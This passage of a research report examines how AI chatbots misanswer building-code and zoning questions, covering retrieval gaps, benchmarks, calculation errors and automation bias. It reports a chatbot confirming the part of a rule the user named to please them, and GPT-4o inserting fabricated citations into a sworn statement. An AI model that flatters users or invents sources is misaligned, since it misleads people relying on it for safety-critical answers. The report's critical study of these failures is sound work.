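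A model that writes and runs a short program avoids most arithmetic errors, and according to the GPT-4 response, language models are good at writing such programs. But a program can only test the rules that someone puts into it. If it checks the two minimum dimensions but not the area, it will pass the 20-by-24-inch window.

### Facts nobody asked for

In Olathe, Kansas, whether a basement remodel needs an escape opening depends on the history of the house. *Section R310.6 Amended* of the city's code exempts houses whose original building permit predates September 15, 2001. The exemption also depends on whether anyone has enlarged the basement since then and whether it has ever contained a sleeping area. The requirement applies again if any living space in the basement is turned into a bedroom.

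A chatbot may answer without asking when the city issued the permit, whether the basement has been enlarged or whether anyone will sleep there, as a good human adviser would. The Institution of Structural Engineers advises engineers to treat a language model like an inexperienced junior colleague, but warns that the model is overconfident and unlikely to ask for help. The Institution recommends telling the model where the structure is, what type it is and what it is made of, and, for historic buildings, how old it is and why it is being altered.

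This advice works well for engineers, who know which facts matter, but a homeowner has no particular reason to mention the date of a previous owner's permit.

The International Code Council's own AI assistant also relies on the user to ask a precise question. The council's *Navigate Complex Building Codes with the Power of Expert-Trained AI* advises users to ask about a "Group R-2 occupancy", the code's category for apartment buildings and similar housing, rather than simply asking when sprinklers are required. The assistant also limits questions to 500 characters, which is enough for one clear question but leaves little room to describe a complicated project.

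### The answer the user wanted

An owner who has already bought the 20-by-24-inch window might ask, "This meets the 20-by-24 minimum, doesn't it?" A chatbot can truthfully say yes. It would be more useful to say that the window meets the minimum dimensions but is too small to use, though the owner will not want to hear that. Like Josh Autenrieth's prompts about 3M, the question invites a particular answer. It mentions only one part of the rule, so the chatbot can confirm that part and ignore the rest.

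User ratings could make this worse. The Council uses ratings of its assistant's answers to identify the subjects the assistant handles well. An owner who is wrongly told that a window passes has no reason to rate the answer badly until an inspector rejects the window, perhaps months later. The Council says its own experts also test and improve the assistant, which should catch some errors that users miss.

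### How retrieval works, and where it breaks

Retrieval should prevent many of these failures, because the model answers from the code's text instead of from memory. A typical system splits the code into passages, often a few paragraphs long, and converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Passages on similar subjects get similar numbers. When a user asks a question, the system converts it in the same way, finds the passages with the closest numbers, and gives them to the model with the question so it can write an answer. Many systems also search for matching keywords.

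The model receives only the passages the search finds. In Madison County's edition, the minimum area has its own numbered subsection, so a system that splits the code by subsection would separate it from the minimum width and height. A question about how wide and high a window must be most closely matches the passages on width and height. The model could receive those, miss the passage on area, and give the same answer that misled the homeowner. Its citations would be real, and anyone who checked them would find that they supported the answer.

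More distant sections are even easier to miss. A full answer about a basement window may need the definition of a grade floor opening, the rules for the well outside the window, and a local amendment in another document. These passages may not resemble the user's question, and a search for similar text doesn't follow cross-references unless a developer programs it to.

Differences in vocabulary can also make the relevant code section hard to find. Builders and homeowners usually say "egress window", but Mathewson (2019), in *Emergency Escape and Rescue Openings*, notes that this phrase appears nowhere in the residential code. A simple keyword search of the code for it would find nothing. A search by meaning would probably still find the right section, but on the open web it would also turn up unofficial pages that use the same everyday words.

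Some of those pages are badly wrong. Window Permit Guide's *Egress Window Size Requirements for Basement Bedrooms* gives the minimum for a grade floor opening as 20.4 square feet, when the correct figure is 5. It also wrongly describes the residential code as setting federal minimums. A chatbot that retrieved this page could repeat both errors and cite the page as its source.

An AI system can also retrieve the official documents and still miss a requirement that they leave out. In *An AI-driven framework for evaluating local and state authorities’ permitting processes*, Desai, Renganathan and colleagues (2026) used a language model to collect and analyze American permit documents for electric vehicle chargers. The model found the official documents but probably missed many mandatory zoning requirements, which those documents often omit.

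Zoning rules often require a business to have a minimum number of parking spaces. Putting a charger in an existing space can take the business below that number, and it may then need a variance, which is special permission to depart from the rule. A chatbot could draw on the city's entire charger checklist and still fail to mention this.

The Council's assistant has a different gap, in its coverage of state and local rules. It covers the model codes from 2015 to 2024 and a growing list of state codes. If it does not yet cover a state's amendments, it answers from the "best matched" model codes and displays a message saying so. Users choose a state or a model code, not a city, so the assistant would apparently miss local rules such as Scottsdale's sprinkler ordinance. The Council does tell users never to take an AI's word for it, and it links each answer to the code sections used. Users can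 check the answer against those sections, but the links do little to reveal a missing amendment.

### When the rules themselves are unclear

Some wrong answers start with badly written rules. Olathe's basement exemption applies only if the basement has not been enlarged since 2001 "or" never contains a sleeping area, so read literally, either condition is enough. But the next sentence, on converting rooms to bedrooms, suggests that the city cares about sleeping areas even if the basement has not been enlarged. A human reader could be unsure what the city meant and would have to ask, while a chatbot is more likely to choose one reading and present it as the rule.

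Desai and colleagues tried to measure how clear 175 local permit documents on electric vehicle chargers were. They scored each from 0 to 5, mainly by checking whether it contained useful information such as a checklist, review times and references to specific code sections. The average score was 1.8, and only five documents scored 4 or more. Only 11 of the 175 explained when a commercial charger did not need a zoning review.

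The score mostly counts missing information, so the researchers went too far when they interpreted the average, in a preprint of the same paper, as meaning that half of the requirements were ambiguous. A document can omit review times and still state every technical rule clearly. The scores also came from a database that the language model had built, so a document may have lost points because the model missed something in it.

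They observed that the model worked best on documents with clear headings and standard terms, and struggled with ambiguous wording, unstated requirements and charger rules buried in broader regulations. *Large Language Model-Driven Code Compliance Checking in Building Information Modeling* (Madireddy, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports similar difficulties in its review of earlier research. Building codes are full of cross-references and regional variations, and language models can have trouble with nested clauses and conditions. Applicants are also more likely to ask a chatbot about a confusing rule than a clear one, so they may be using AI most for the rules it handles least reliably.

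### Who may read the code

A chatbot may also lack the relevant text because a publisher restricts access to it. Private organizations own the copyright in model codes and many referenced standards, and they pay for their work partly by selling copies. The International Code Council publishes its codes on a website with a notice that they are "not available for Large Language Model training, consumption, or reproduction". The council's *ICC Website Terms of Use* (2023) also forbid users to collect its material with robots or data-mining tools.

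These terms show what the Council permits, but not what AI companies have done. Models could have learned much of the code from other sources, since Aberdeen's handout and many other city documents reproduce parts of it. Those parts would come from different editions and local versions, which may be one reason models mix them up.

Other standards bodies restrict AI too. IICRC (2026), which writes standards for cleaning and restoring damaged buildings, forbids members of its drafting committees from putting text from its draft or published documents into AI prompts. If a publisher applied such a rule to ordinary users, they could not paste a clause into a chatbot and ask what it meant, which is one of the simplest ways to make sure the model has the right text.

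According to Gulf Construction, Ed Cilurso, a product manager at the Council, warns that general AI tools may misinterpret codes or use the wrong sources. The warning is fair, but the Council sells a competing assistant and imposes restrictions that make it harder for general tools to use the right source.

American courts are still deciding how far publishers can restrict access to standards that have become law. In April 2024 UpCodes, which runs a searchable library of building codes, published without a license the ten ASTM standards cited in the 2018 building code. ASTM sued for copyright infringement and asked for an order to take the standards down while the case continued. A federal appeals court refused on April 7, 2026 (LawNext, *Third Circuit rules that UpCodes publication of incorporated building standards is likely fair use*, 2026).

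The court found that UpCodes was likely to succeed on its fair use defense, which allows some copying without permission. ASTM publishes standards to inform industry of current best practice, whereas UpCodes publishes the versions that governments have adopted to tell people what the law is. The court accepted that UpCodes had to copy whole standards because the building code incorporates them in full.

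ASTM has a serious argument against free copies of its standards. It earns about 70% of its revenue from selling standards and might produce fewer if free copies cut that income sharply. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Am. Soc’y for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc* (2026), the court acknowledged this risk but lacked the evidence to judge it, partly because nobody had shown how much ASTM earns from standards that have become law. The decision is preliminary, and the case continues.

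The ruling does not settle whether AI companies may use codes. Robertson (2026), in *US 3rd Circuit fair-use opinion could benefit AI companies*, suggests that the ruling may help them but could be difficult to apply to AI. A chatbot that quotes an adopted standard to explain the law seems fairly similar to UpCodes. Copying every edition to train a general model is harder to defend in the same way. The April ruling also covered only ASTM's standards, and the International Code Council has brought its own lawsuit against UpCodes over the model codes, which it describes in *Supreme Court decision bolsters the Code Council’s copyright case* (2020).

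### What web search has improved

Newer models that can search the web and run programs have probably reduced three of the seven failures. They can look up which edition of the code a city uses instead of relying on training data that may be out of date, check that a section exists before citing it, and use a program for multiplication and unit conversion. These improvements are inferred from how the tools work, and testing is needed to show how often current models still make such errors.

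Search has helped less consistently with amendments, exceptions and cross-references. A model that keeps searching, or reads a whole chapter at once, is more likely to find them than one that works from a few short extracts. But the model has to detect that something is missing, and the official text has to be available.

A web search can't supply project facts that the user has left out, and it doesn't fix a model's tendency to agree with the user. For example, a current model can find Scottsdale's sprinkler requirement for new houses in seconds if the user names the city, but if the user mentions only Arizona, the model may find only the state's ban on local sprinkler requirements.

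## How often do AI systems get codes and standards wrong?

In published tests, AI systems answered between about one in ten and more than half of the questions wrong. The error rate depends mostly on what the testers ask and what they give the model to read. Models score highest on four-option multiple-choice questions about general principles, and much lower when they have to read a value from a table or check a whole design.

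Stronger models have since replaced nearly all the ones in these tests, so the scores are better evidence of which tasks are hard than of how often the best models fail today.

### Hong Kong's fire code

In *Towards a Benchmark for Fire Safety Code Interpretation in the Hong Kong AEC Industry*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on Hong Kong's code of practice for fire safety in buildings. The test has 400 multiple-choice questions and 100 open-ended ones, in the style of Hong Kong's qualifying exam for architects. OpenAI's GPT-5 drafted the questions, and each one stayed in the test only if two expert reviewers both considered it valid.

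Architects and fire engineers graded the answers to the open questions without knowing which model had written them. Grading is expensive, so they covered only five sets of answers. Two of these came from Google's Gemini 3 Flash, one with its extended reasoning mode on and one with it off.

| Model | Multiple choice, Hong Kong named (%) | Multiple choice, Hong Kong not named (%) | Open questions, accuracy score out of 100 |
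|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | 90.0 | 83.8 | not graded |
| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning on | 89.3 | 86.0 | 64.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning off | 88.5 | 85.8 | 61.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 86.0 | 81.3 | 65.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.5 | 78.8 | 57.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.5 | 73.0 | 57.4 |

The companies behind these models have all released stronger ones since.

The multiple-choice scores probably overstate how well the models know the code. In one sample question, an office tenant wants to run an escape route through a locked storeroom that holds paper and solvents. The correct option is to route it somewhere else, which a sensible person could choose without having read the code. Even DeepSeek-7B, a small model that scored lowest, got 66% right, while guessing among four options would get about 25%.

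Leaving out the words "Hong Kong" lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by about five points and Gemini 3 Flash's by about three. If most of the questions had depended on local rules, the scores should have dropped much more. The test is therefore weak evidence about local amendments such as Scottsdale's.

The open questions are closer to what an owner would ask. One describes a restaurant for 80 people whose main glass door swings inward. Hong Kong doesn't allow this, because a door serving more than 30 people must open in the direction of escape.

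Claude Opus 4.5's average of 66 on these questions includes partial credit, so it is not the percentage of questions the model answered correctly. A fully accurate answer earned 100 points, one with a minor inaccuracy 90, one that left out critical information 60, one with invented content 30, and one that fundamentally misunderstood the rule 0. A chatbot that correctly described the restaurant door's width and hardware but never mentioned the swing could therefore score 60 with an answer that would leave the owner with an illegal door.

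Most of the graded answers had what the rubric calls major issues, which also include citing a real but irrelevant clause. The models would have failed more than half the time if passing had required an answer with no more than minor inaccuracies.

These grades also have problems. Some graders became more skeptical and gave lower scores once they knew an AI system had written the text. Qiu and colleagues also dropped 32 of the 100 open questions because the experts disagreed too much about the answers. The small Qwen model scored almost the same as GPT-4.1, which suggests that the grades do not distinguish good answers from poor ones very well. For every model, though, the experts rated clarity higher than accuracy.

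### Tables and whole designs

In a larger test, models scored lower as the questions got closer to design work. Liang, Huang and colleagues (2025) wrote or collected 4,800 questions on Chinese architecture, engineering and construction for *AECBench* and gave them to nine models. DeepSeek-R1 did best overall in a group that included OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini. Stronger models have since replaced all nine.

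Every model scored at least 95% on technical terms. On questions that paraphrased a code provision and asked what it required, scores ranged from 54% to 84%. The 261 compliance questions were much harder. Each described a design with several features, and the model had to decide whether the design met the code and choose the correct reason for any violation from four options. DeepSeek-R1 got 52% right, o3-mini 49% and GPT-4o 43%. GLM-4-Plus got less than 8%, so far below what guessing would score that it probably had trouble with something besides the code, such as the required answer format.

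The models were surprisingly bad at tables. One model answered 30 mm when asked for the minimum concrete cover on a beam, which is the thickness of concrete that protects the steel inside. The correct answer is 40 mm, because the table gives 35 mm for the conditions in the question and a note underneath adds 5 mm for weaker concrete.

On average, the nine models correctly answered 45% of the questions about reading a table and 41% of those about applying one to a design. Liang and colleagues then supplied the table's contents with the question. When experts had rewritten the table as ordinary sentences, the averages rose to 99% and 87%. When another model, GPT-4.1, had converted an image of the table, they rose only to 73% and 68%, partly because the conversion often garbled merged cells.

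The 99% is impressive, but the experts had already done much of the work by preparing the text supplied to the model. For the beam, that text gave the 35 mm figure for the right conditions and the note about adding 5 mm, so the model only had to identify that the note applied and do the addition. An engineer who can prepare that text already knows which table to use and has nearly found the answer.

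A model can also answer a short question correctly and then get the same fact wrong in a long document. When asked what earthquake intensity a building in one district of Wuhan must be designed to resist, a model correctly answered 6 degrees, but it used 7 degrees when it wrote a full design report for a building there. An engineer who tests a chatbot with a few quick questions could therefore trust its reports too much.

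No model scored above 60 out of 100 on writing such documents. DeepSeek-R1 graded the documents, including its own, against criteria written by experts. In a separate check of AI graders, models gave an average of about 4 out of 10 to documents that experts had rated between 0 and 2, so AI graders can overrate very poor work.

### Giving the model the right document

*AECBench* varied the text it gave the model for only one type of question, while Samsami and Sayed (2026) varied it for a whole test in *Grounding Large Language Models (LLMs) in Agency Standards*. They wrote 70 questions for inspectors on road and bridge projects, ten from each of seven public documents. Three models answered the questions from memory, then with five short passages retrieved by a search, and then with the full document.

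Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers for accuracy on a scale from 1 to 5. Between 56% and 64% of the answers from memory scored 2 or lower, which Samsami and Sayed treat as factually unacceptable. With retrieval, the share fell to 7% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 10% for GPT-4o mini and 19% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A licensed engineer graded 75 of the answers separately and was within one point of the AI grader on 83% of them. The researchers chose small models cheap enough for an agency to give all its inspectors, and stronger models already existed.

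The improvement is real, but the figure for answers from memory is misleading because some questions make sense only to someone who has the document. One asks for the name of the engineer on "the second drawing", and all three models replied that they didn't have it. Those replies got the lowest score, although they were the best possible without the document.

Another question, which doesn't name the bridge, is what diameter of tie-off cable "is used for fall protection". The drawings for that bridge specify 3/8 inch. Claude Haiku 4.5 stated that 5/8 inch was standard, a confident error that could mislead an inspector. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered that there was no single standard diameter because it depended on the engineered design. That answer seems right for the question as worded, but it also got the lowest score.

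Samsami and Sayed conclude that models without documents "rarely declined to answer", but the sample answers they print suggest otherwise. Of the nine answers from memory, only Claude's answer about the cable commits to a single wrong figure, and most of the rest decline or ask for more information. Nine answers are too few to show how common each kind of failure was across the whole test. But a score that combines refusals with invented figures is of little use for judging safety, because a refusal delays the inspector by a few minutes, whereas an invented cable size could kill someone.

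The retrieval results also come from favorable conditions that a homeowner asking about a basement window would not have. The search looked only in the document that contained the answer, as if the inspector already knew which one to open, and 66 of the 70 questions had an answer stated directly in the text.

### Minneapolis's zoning code

Answers are harder to find when they are spread over several sections, as they often are in zoning codes, which control what people may build on a lot and where. Researchers at the Urban Institute, an American think tank, tested models on Minneapolis's 467-page zoning code. Purohit and Axelrod explain in *Could Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Large Language Models Help Make Local Zoning Codes* that some local leaders wanted chatbots to answer development questions but hesitated to adopt tools that nobody had properly vetted.

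According to the experiment's code, Urban Institute's *LLM Benchmarking*, the researchers split the zoning code into passages in three ways and indexed each version with two search models. They then held multi-turn conversations with the language models, giving them the passages the search found. The models included Mistral's Pixtral Large, OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, which is small enough to run on a phone.

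The results come from a secondhand account, an article on a home-building website. *AI Checked Your Handrail Height in Seconds* (Chen, 2026) reports that the researchers asked questions as two imaginary users, a developer planning an apartment building and a homeowner who wanted to add a second, smaller home to a lot. When an answer depended on several sections of the code, the search returned relevant text mixed with irrelevant text, and the models could not separate the two. The researchers also uploaded the whole code to ChatGPT 5.1, which OpenAI has since replaced with stronger models. This did not help, which they blamed on "information overload".

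Chen gives no accuracy rates, but describes the models' answers as confident and missing critical provisions, while also crediting the models with flagging questions they couldn't answer. These descriptions are hard to reconcile, though they could apply to different questions. Without counts, a reader can't tell which happened more often.

The failed upload seems to conflict with the inspection test, in which models did slightly better with a full document than with retrieved passages. The results probably differ because of the questions and the length of the documents. Nearly all the inspectors' questions could be answered from one place in a document, and the researchers left the longest document, a 247-page manual, out of the full-document part of the test because it was too long. In Minneapolis, the models had to find several related rules in a document almost twice as long as that manual.

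Chen argues instead that building codes suit a machine because they consist of measurable rules, such as a handrail height of 34 to 38 inches, while zoning codes depend on judgments, such as whether a building fits the character of its neighborhood. This explanation has some merit, since nobody can mark an answer about neighborhood character right or wrong with much confidence. But Chen's main example of failure is a question about setbacks, the minimum distances between a building and the edges of its lot, which are also measurable. The models apparently failed because the rule was spread across several places, which also happens in building codes, as the escape window and concrete beam examples show.

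### Yes-or-no questions and numbers

*A large language model-based chatbot system framework for urban planners* (2026) describes a chatbot that searches a database of municipal bylaws and zoning rules, including text freshly collected from the web. In a test in six Canadian cities, the chatbot correctly answered 72% to 92% of yes-or-no questions but only 40% to 70% of questions with a numerical answer.

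The chatbot uses GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. It still beat the newer GPT-4o and Llama 3.2, presumably because it had better access to the bylaws. Stronger models have since replaced all three.

Part of the gap comes from guessing. Suppose a chatbot can answer some yes-or-no questions correctly without guessing and guesses at random on the rest. To score 72%, it needs to answer only 44% without guessing, because half of its guesses on the other 56% will be right. To score 92%, it needs to answer 84% without guessing. Random guesses rarely produce the right number, so the chatbot's scores on numerical rules may be only slightly higher than the share it could answer without guessing.

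The gap still matters to a designer, because drawings require specific numbers. A yes-or-no answer can tell an owner that the city allows a second home on the lot, but to draw it, the designer also needs the maximum height, the maximum floor area, and the front, side and rear setbacks. If the chatbot gets each of those five numbers right 70% of the time, and the errors are independent, it will get all five right only about 17% of the time. At 40% accuracy for each number, it will get all five right about 1% of the time.

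Real errors are unlikely to be fully independent, since a chatbot that has found the right page may get every number from it. But one wrong setback is enough for the city to return the drawings, even if the yes-or-no answer was correct.

### Structural calculations

Engineers also use chatbots to calculate the forces in a structure, which they need before they can check the structure against a standard. In Structure magazine, Robert Dowell and Althaf Shajihan, engineers at San Diego State University, compared OpenAI's GPT-5, including its more powerful Thinking and Pro versions, with hand calculation. OpenAI has since released stronger models.

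Dowell and Shajihan tested ChatGPT on five problems involving statically indeterminate structures, such as a beam resting on three supports. These structures have more supports or connections than the balance of forces alone can account for, so the engineer must also work out how much each part bends. Dowell and Shajihan gave ChatGPT a picture of each problem and told it to think thoroughly and satisfy the governing physics. They ran every problem three times from scratch. Where ChatGPT's answer differed from theirs, they checked their own with another hand method.

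ChatGPT read the drawings correctly, including the lengths, loads and supports. It chose a standard textbook method, then wrote and ran a Python program to apply it. Its answers were still often wrong, sometimes by a wide margin, and it could fail on a problem it had solved correctly in another attempt. On one problem it used three different methods in three attempts.

Running a program can't correct a mistake in how the model sets up the problem. Dowell and Shajihan say answers vary because a language model can follow a slightly different path on each attempt. An engineer who asks only once would not see that variation. Asking three times is an easy check. If all three answers differ, at least two must be wrong, although three matching answers could still share a mistake.

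Five problems are too few for an error rate. The engineers also gave ChatGPT no help, and they accept that guidance would have improved its results. They recommend using a chatbot to prepare the input for ordinary structural software, which is also how an engineer would be more likely to use one in practice.

Models also had difficulty with calculation in other tests. In *AECBench*, DeepSeek-R1 correctly answered 79% of the multiple-choice calculation questions in architectural and structural design, and GPT-4o answered 40% correctly. Conffab's *Your AI Can’t Engineer (Yet)*, a summary of a talk, describes early results from another set of engineering tasks, including one on the power supply for a fire alarm circuit. In those results, no model reached top marks even on simple tasks.

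### Training a model to write the checks

Developers can have a model turn the rules into a program that checks designs, instead of asking the model whether a design complies. People can inspect and test the program before anyone relies on it. In their study of Singapore's building rules, Shi and colleagues trained Mistral 7B, a small model, to write outlines of such programs. An outline names the program's parts and shows how they fit together, and programmers fill in the working code.

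The training had two stages. The model first learned from 664 examples, each pairing a rule with the outline of a program that people had written and tested. It then wrote several outlines for the same rule, and each received a reward based on how many of its names matched the human version. If the two outlines contained ten different names in total and shared eight, the match was 0.8. The training favored outlines that scored above their group's average.

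On 68 further rules, the second stage reduced the number of changes needed to match the human version by up to 21% for structure and up to 41% for text. The model also outperformed leading general-purpose models given a few worked examples.

These figures measure how close the outlines were to the correct ones, not how many were right. An outline can be 41% closer and still leave out an exception. The researchers removed duplicate pairs, but some test rules still shared their text or their correct outline with training examples, which probably made the test easier. They didn't use the outlines to check any buildings.

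Shi and colleagues also cite results for SNACC, an older system that did check designs. It converts code text into logical rules without a language model. On one chapter of the 2009 International Building Code, it found 98.7% of the violations, and about one in eight of its warnings was false. SNACC did far better than any language model did on the compliance questions in *AECBench*, but the tasks were very different. SNACC applied a single chapter and took its facts from a digital building model, whereas the language models had to answer questions on many codes from memory.

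### What newer models may change

None of these tests used the strongest models of late 2026, but two comparisons give some idea of what those models are likely to do better.

DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 are almost identical in design and size, but R1 had extra training in reasoning. In *AECBench*, R1 scored 79% on calculations in architectural and structural design, compared with 58% for V3, and 52% on compliance checks, compared with 35%. But in the Hong Kong test, turning on the reasoning mode added less than one point to Gemini 3 Flash's multiple-choice score and about three points to DeepSeek's.

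Better reasoning therefore seems to help most when the model has to work something out, and less when it doesn't know the local rule. Newer models are probably much better at calculations, but they still need the text of local rules.

### From a test score to a real project

Even an up-to-date score would not be an error rate for real projects, partly because test writers remove questions without an agreed answer. During the review of *AECBench*, an expert noticed that one Chinese regulation treats universities as schools for earthquake design and another does not. The team changed the question to ask about a primary school. An architect designing a university building has to ask the authority which reading applies. Qiu and colleagues note that Hong Kong's Buildings Department itself may interpret the same provision in different ways.

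A test question also directs the model to the relevant detail. The question about the restaurant mentions that the door swings inward, but a real owner might ask only whether the entrance looks all right, or send a floor plan. Checking a real design requires both reading drawings and knowing the codes. *MMArch* (2026), a test of how well models reason about architectural figures, groups earlier tests of these two skills separately in its overview.

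The software around the model also affects the results. Mankodiya, Gallik and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on tasks involving construction drawings and coordination between sheets in *AEC-Bench*, a separate test despite the similar name. They found that certain tools improved the results of models from different companies. A score therefore applies to a model with a particular set of tools and documents, and someone typing the same question into a free chatbot may get a worse answer.

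The proportion of violations in a test also affects how many of a checker's warnings are correct. A hypothetical checker might catch 99% of violations and wrongly flag 5% of compliant items. In a test of 1,000 items, half of them violations, it would raise 520 warnings, 95% of them correct. In a real set of plans with 1,000 items and only ten violations, it would raise about 60 warnings, about 50 of them false. The checker's error rates are the same in both cases, but a reviewer using it on the real plans might soon stop reading the warnings.

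Finally, most scores count all wrong answers equally. Suppose one model tells the owner of a café for 20 people that its door must swing outward, when the rule applies only to places for more than 30 people. Another model tells the owner of an 80-seat restaurant that an inward-swinging door is fine. The first error makes the café owner pay for an unnecessary change, while the second could trap the restaurant's customers in a fire.

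## Why do competent people fail to notice the error?

People accept wrong answers about building codes because the answers read like expert work, checking them takes time, and earlier answers seemed right. Some users also don't know enough to judge an answer. They need different help than professionals who could have checked it but didn't, even when both make the same mistake, such as ordering an undersized window.

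### Users who cannot judge the answer

Kiers (2023) asked ChatGPT about the strength of steel poles that had to support a swinging load. A pole would snap only above 2,500 pounds, but it would bend permanently at 70 to 100 pounds, and a bent pole was useless. ChatGPT answered correctly, but Kiers had asked about breaking, and a structural engineer would have asked about bending first. Kiers had also picked up terms such as "yield strength" from ChatGPT, and using them made the questions feel expert.

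*Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) describes a similar problem among software engineering students. Some relied on AI early in a project, when the first files and modules determine much of a program's design, and later could not understand its output. One said they probably "don't register how often" the AI is incorrect. A homeowner who lets a chatbot lay out a basement apartment could have the same problem, because they would take the layout as given in every later question about windows or stairs.

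Telling these users to check the code helps only a little. A person who has never heard of a grade floor opening will not look up its definition. They probably need to show the design to someone who knows the code.

### Professionals who could have checked

Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies AI and misinformation, missed false citations in his own sworn statement on the dangers of deepfakes. He submitted it for the state in *Kohls v. Ellison*, a challenge to a Minnesota law against political deepfakes in the US District Court for the District of Minnesota. The statement cited two academic articles that do not exist and gave the wrong authors for a third. The other side spotted the fabrication. On January 10, 2025, Judge Laura Provinzino excluded the whole statement, for which Hancock had charged $600 an hour, according to GovTech.

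According to Law360's *4 Do's And Don'ts For Trial Lawyers Using Generative AI* (2025), Hancock used GPT-4o to help with a first draft and typed "cite" wherever he meant to add a citation later. GPT-4o filled in the citations itself, and he did not notice. One should have been to an article he had written.

Hancock knew the subject and agreed with the statements that the false references supported, so they would not have struck him as wrong. His expertise may even have made the error harder to see. An engineer who has used the 2018 code for years could similarly miss the error in an answer based on that edition, because the answer would look familiar.

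Hancock normally runs the citations in his academic articles through reference software, but he skipped that step for a document he signed under penalty of perjury. In *Why you must verify AI-generated content in your expert report*, Mosby (2026) concludes from this case that expert witnesses should not assume they will pick up errors in their own field "by eye".

Gass's *Prudent AI Integration in Technical Decision-Making* describes a designer who asked an AI tool about wiring and breakers for a heat pump installation in a house. The suggestions matched common practice and looked plausible, but they left out the need for wiring suited to wet locations, and some proposed single-pole breakers for equipment that needed two-pole ones. The designer found these errors by comparing each suggestion with the electrical code and the manufacturer's label, while someone who read only the suggestions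 would have had little reason to object.

Checking a chatbot's answers against the code is slow and usually turns up nothing. Suppose a chatbot gets one code question in 20 wrong and each answer takes ten minutes to check. An engineer who checks all 20 spends over three hours to find one mistake. That is worth the time if the mistake would have blocked a fire escape, but the engineer doesn't know beforehand which answer is wrong, and after a dozen correct ones checking starts to feel pointless. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify. If this holds for codes, users will defer most on rules like Scottsdale's sprinkler requirement, which takes several documents to trace.

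An AI answer can also narrow a professional's thinking. In *Can you trust your AI assistant?*, Kacha (2023) had ChatGPT write advice for structural engineers on checking AI output. Kacha found the advice fairly general but impressive, and noticed a tendency to trust it without question and to stop thinking beyond it.

### A slab with half its steel

Engineers trusted software too much long before chatbots existed. CROSS, Britain's confidential scheme for reporting structural and fire safety problems, published a case about a large house whose upper walls did not line up with the walls below, so a concrete slab had to carry the weight across from one to the other. Livesey (2025) explains in *What we're learning from CROSS* that the designers saved time by modelling the masonry walls as thin concrete ones.

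Because of the shortcut, when the designers moved the slab into a second program to work out its reinforcement, the software treated a blockwork wall standing on the slab as a very stiff concrete beam as deep as the wall was high. It calculated that this beam would help hold the slab up, so the slab seemed to sag less and need less steel. Real blockwork can't support a slab this way and only adds weight. The builders put in about half the reinforcement the slab needed, or less than half in Livesey's account.

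People discovered the mistake when the wall cracked. The repair required temporary props and then a heavy steel beam under the wall, which meant removing ceilings and rerouting services.

Ordinary checks would have exposed the problem before construction. According to Livesey, nobody checked the modelling concept or the results, did a basic hand calculation, reviewed the model independently, or had an experienced engineer look over the final drawings. According to the comments published with the report, a quick look at the stresses in the wall would have shown they were wrong for masonry, and it was disturbing that nobody in the office or on site thought the slab looked odd.

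The software's calculations were correct for a wall that did not exist, much as a chatbot's answer can be correct for a town the user doesn't live in. A rough hand calculation would have caught the error in the slab, because the same physics applies everywhere, but it would not catch a missed local amendment, which an engineer can find only by reading the amendment.

Engineers who are wary of AI may still miss a misread code because of how they check its results. Omni Calculator's *86% of Engineers in the US Are Using AI* (2026) found that only 6% of the American engineers surveyed trusted AI results without hesitation. Allwork.Space's *86% of U.S. Engineers Use AI But Only 6% Fully Trust It* (2026) reports that 52% said they checked results with quick manual calculations. Only 29% compared them with textbooks or industry manuals, although that is more likely to catch a misread code.

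For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft Research and Carnegie Mellon University surveyed 319 people who used AI at work at least weekly and collected 936 real examples of that use. People with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking about its output, while those with more confidence in their own skills reported more. This fits the idea that trust replaces checking, but the correlation is between two self-reported measures, and people can't report errors they never noticed.

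### Experiments with deliberately wrong advice

Experiments avoid this problem because the researchers know which advice is wrong. Most of those on working professionals come from medicine.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half got unaltered recommendations, and the others got recommendations with serious errors planted in three of the six cases.

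The physicians who got flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If it came entirely from the three cases with flawed advice, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower. About 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who read the flawed advice was probably even larger.

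However, the trial compared wrong advice with right advice, so some of the gap could come from the help that the group given wrong advice didn't get. That is a smaller problem than being persuaded to abandon a correct diagnosis. Missing help can't explain the result of a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals, which *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also covers. Wrong AI recommendations made the participants significantly less accurate than they were without AI.

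Experience reduces the effect of wrong AI advice, but the effect remains large. *Augmentation or erosion?*, another medical review, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

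Tutors did a little better than lay people in *AI Knows Best?* (2025), which tested decisions about teaching. When the AI gave a wrong label without an explanation, tutors answered wrongly 66% of the time and the lay people, who were recruited online, 76%. Participants who saw no AI suggestions made significantly fewer mistakes on the same questions. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found that extra training gave much stronger protection, but it studied only 20 radiology residents.

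### When people reject good advice

No published experiment of this quality appears to have tested practicing structural engineers reading a building code. *DUCTILE* (2026) covers real analysis work done with an AI agent, but by only two engineers. One handed over the whole task, and the other went step by step.

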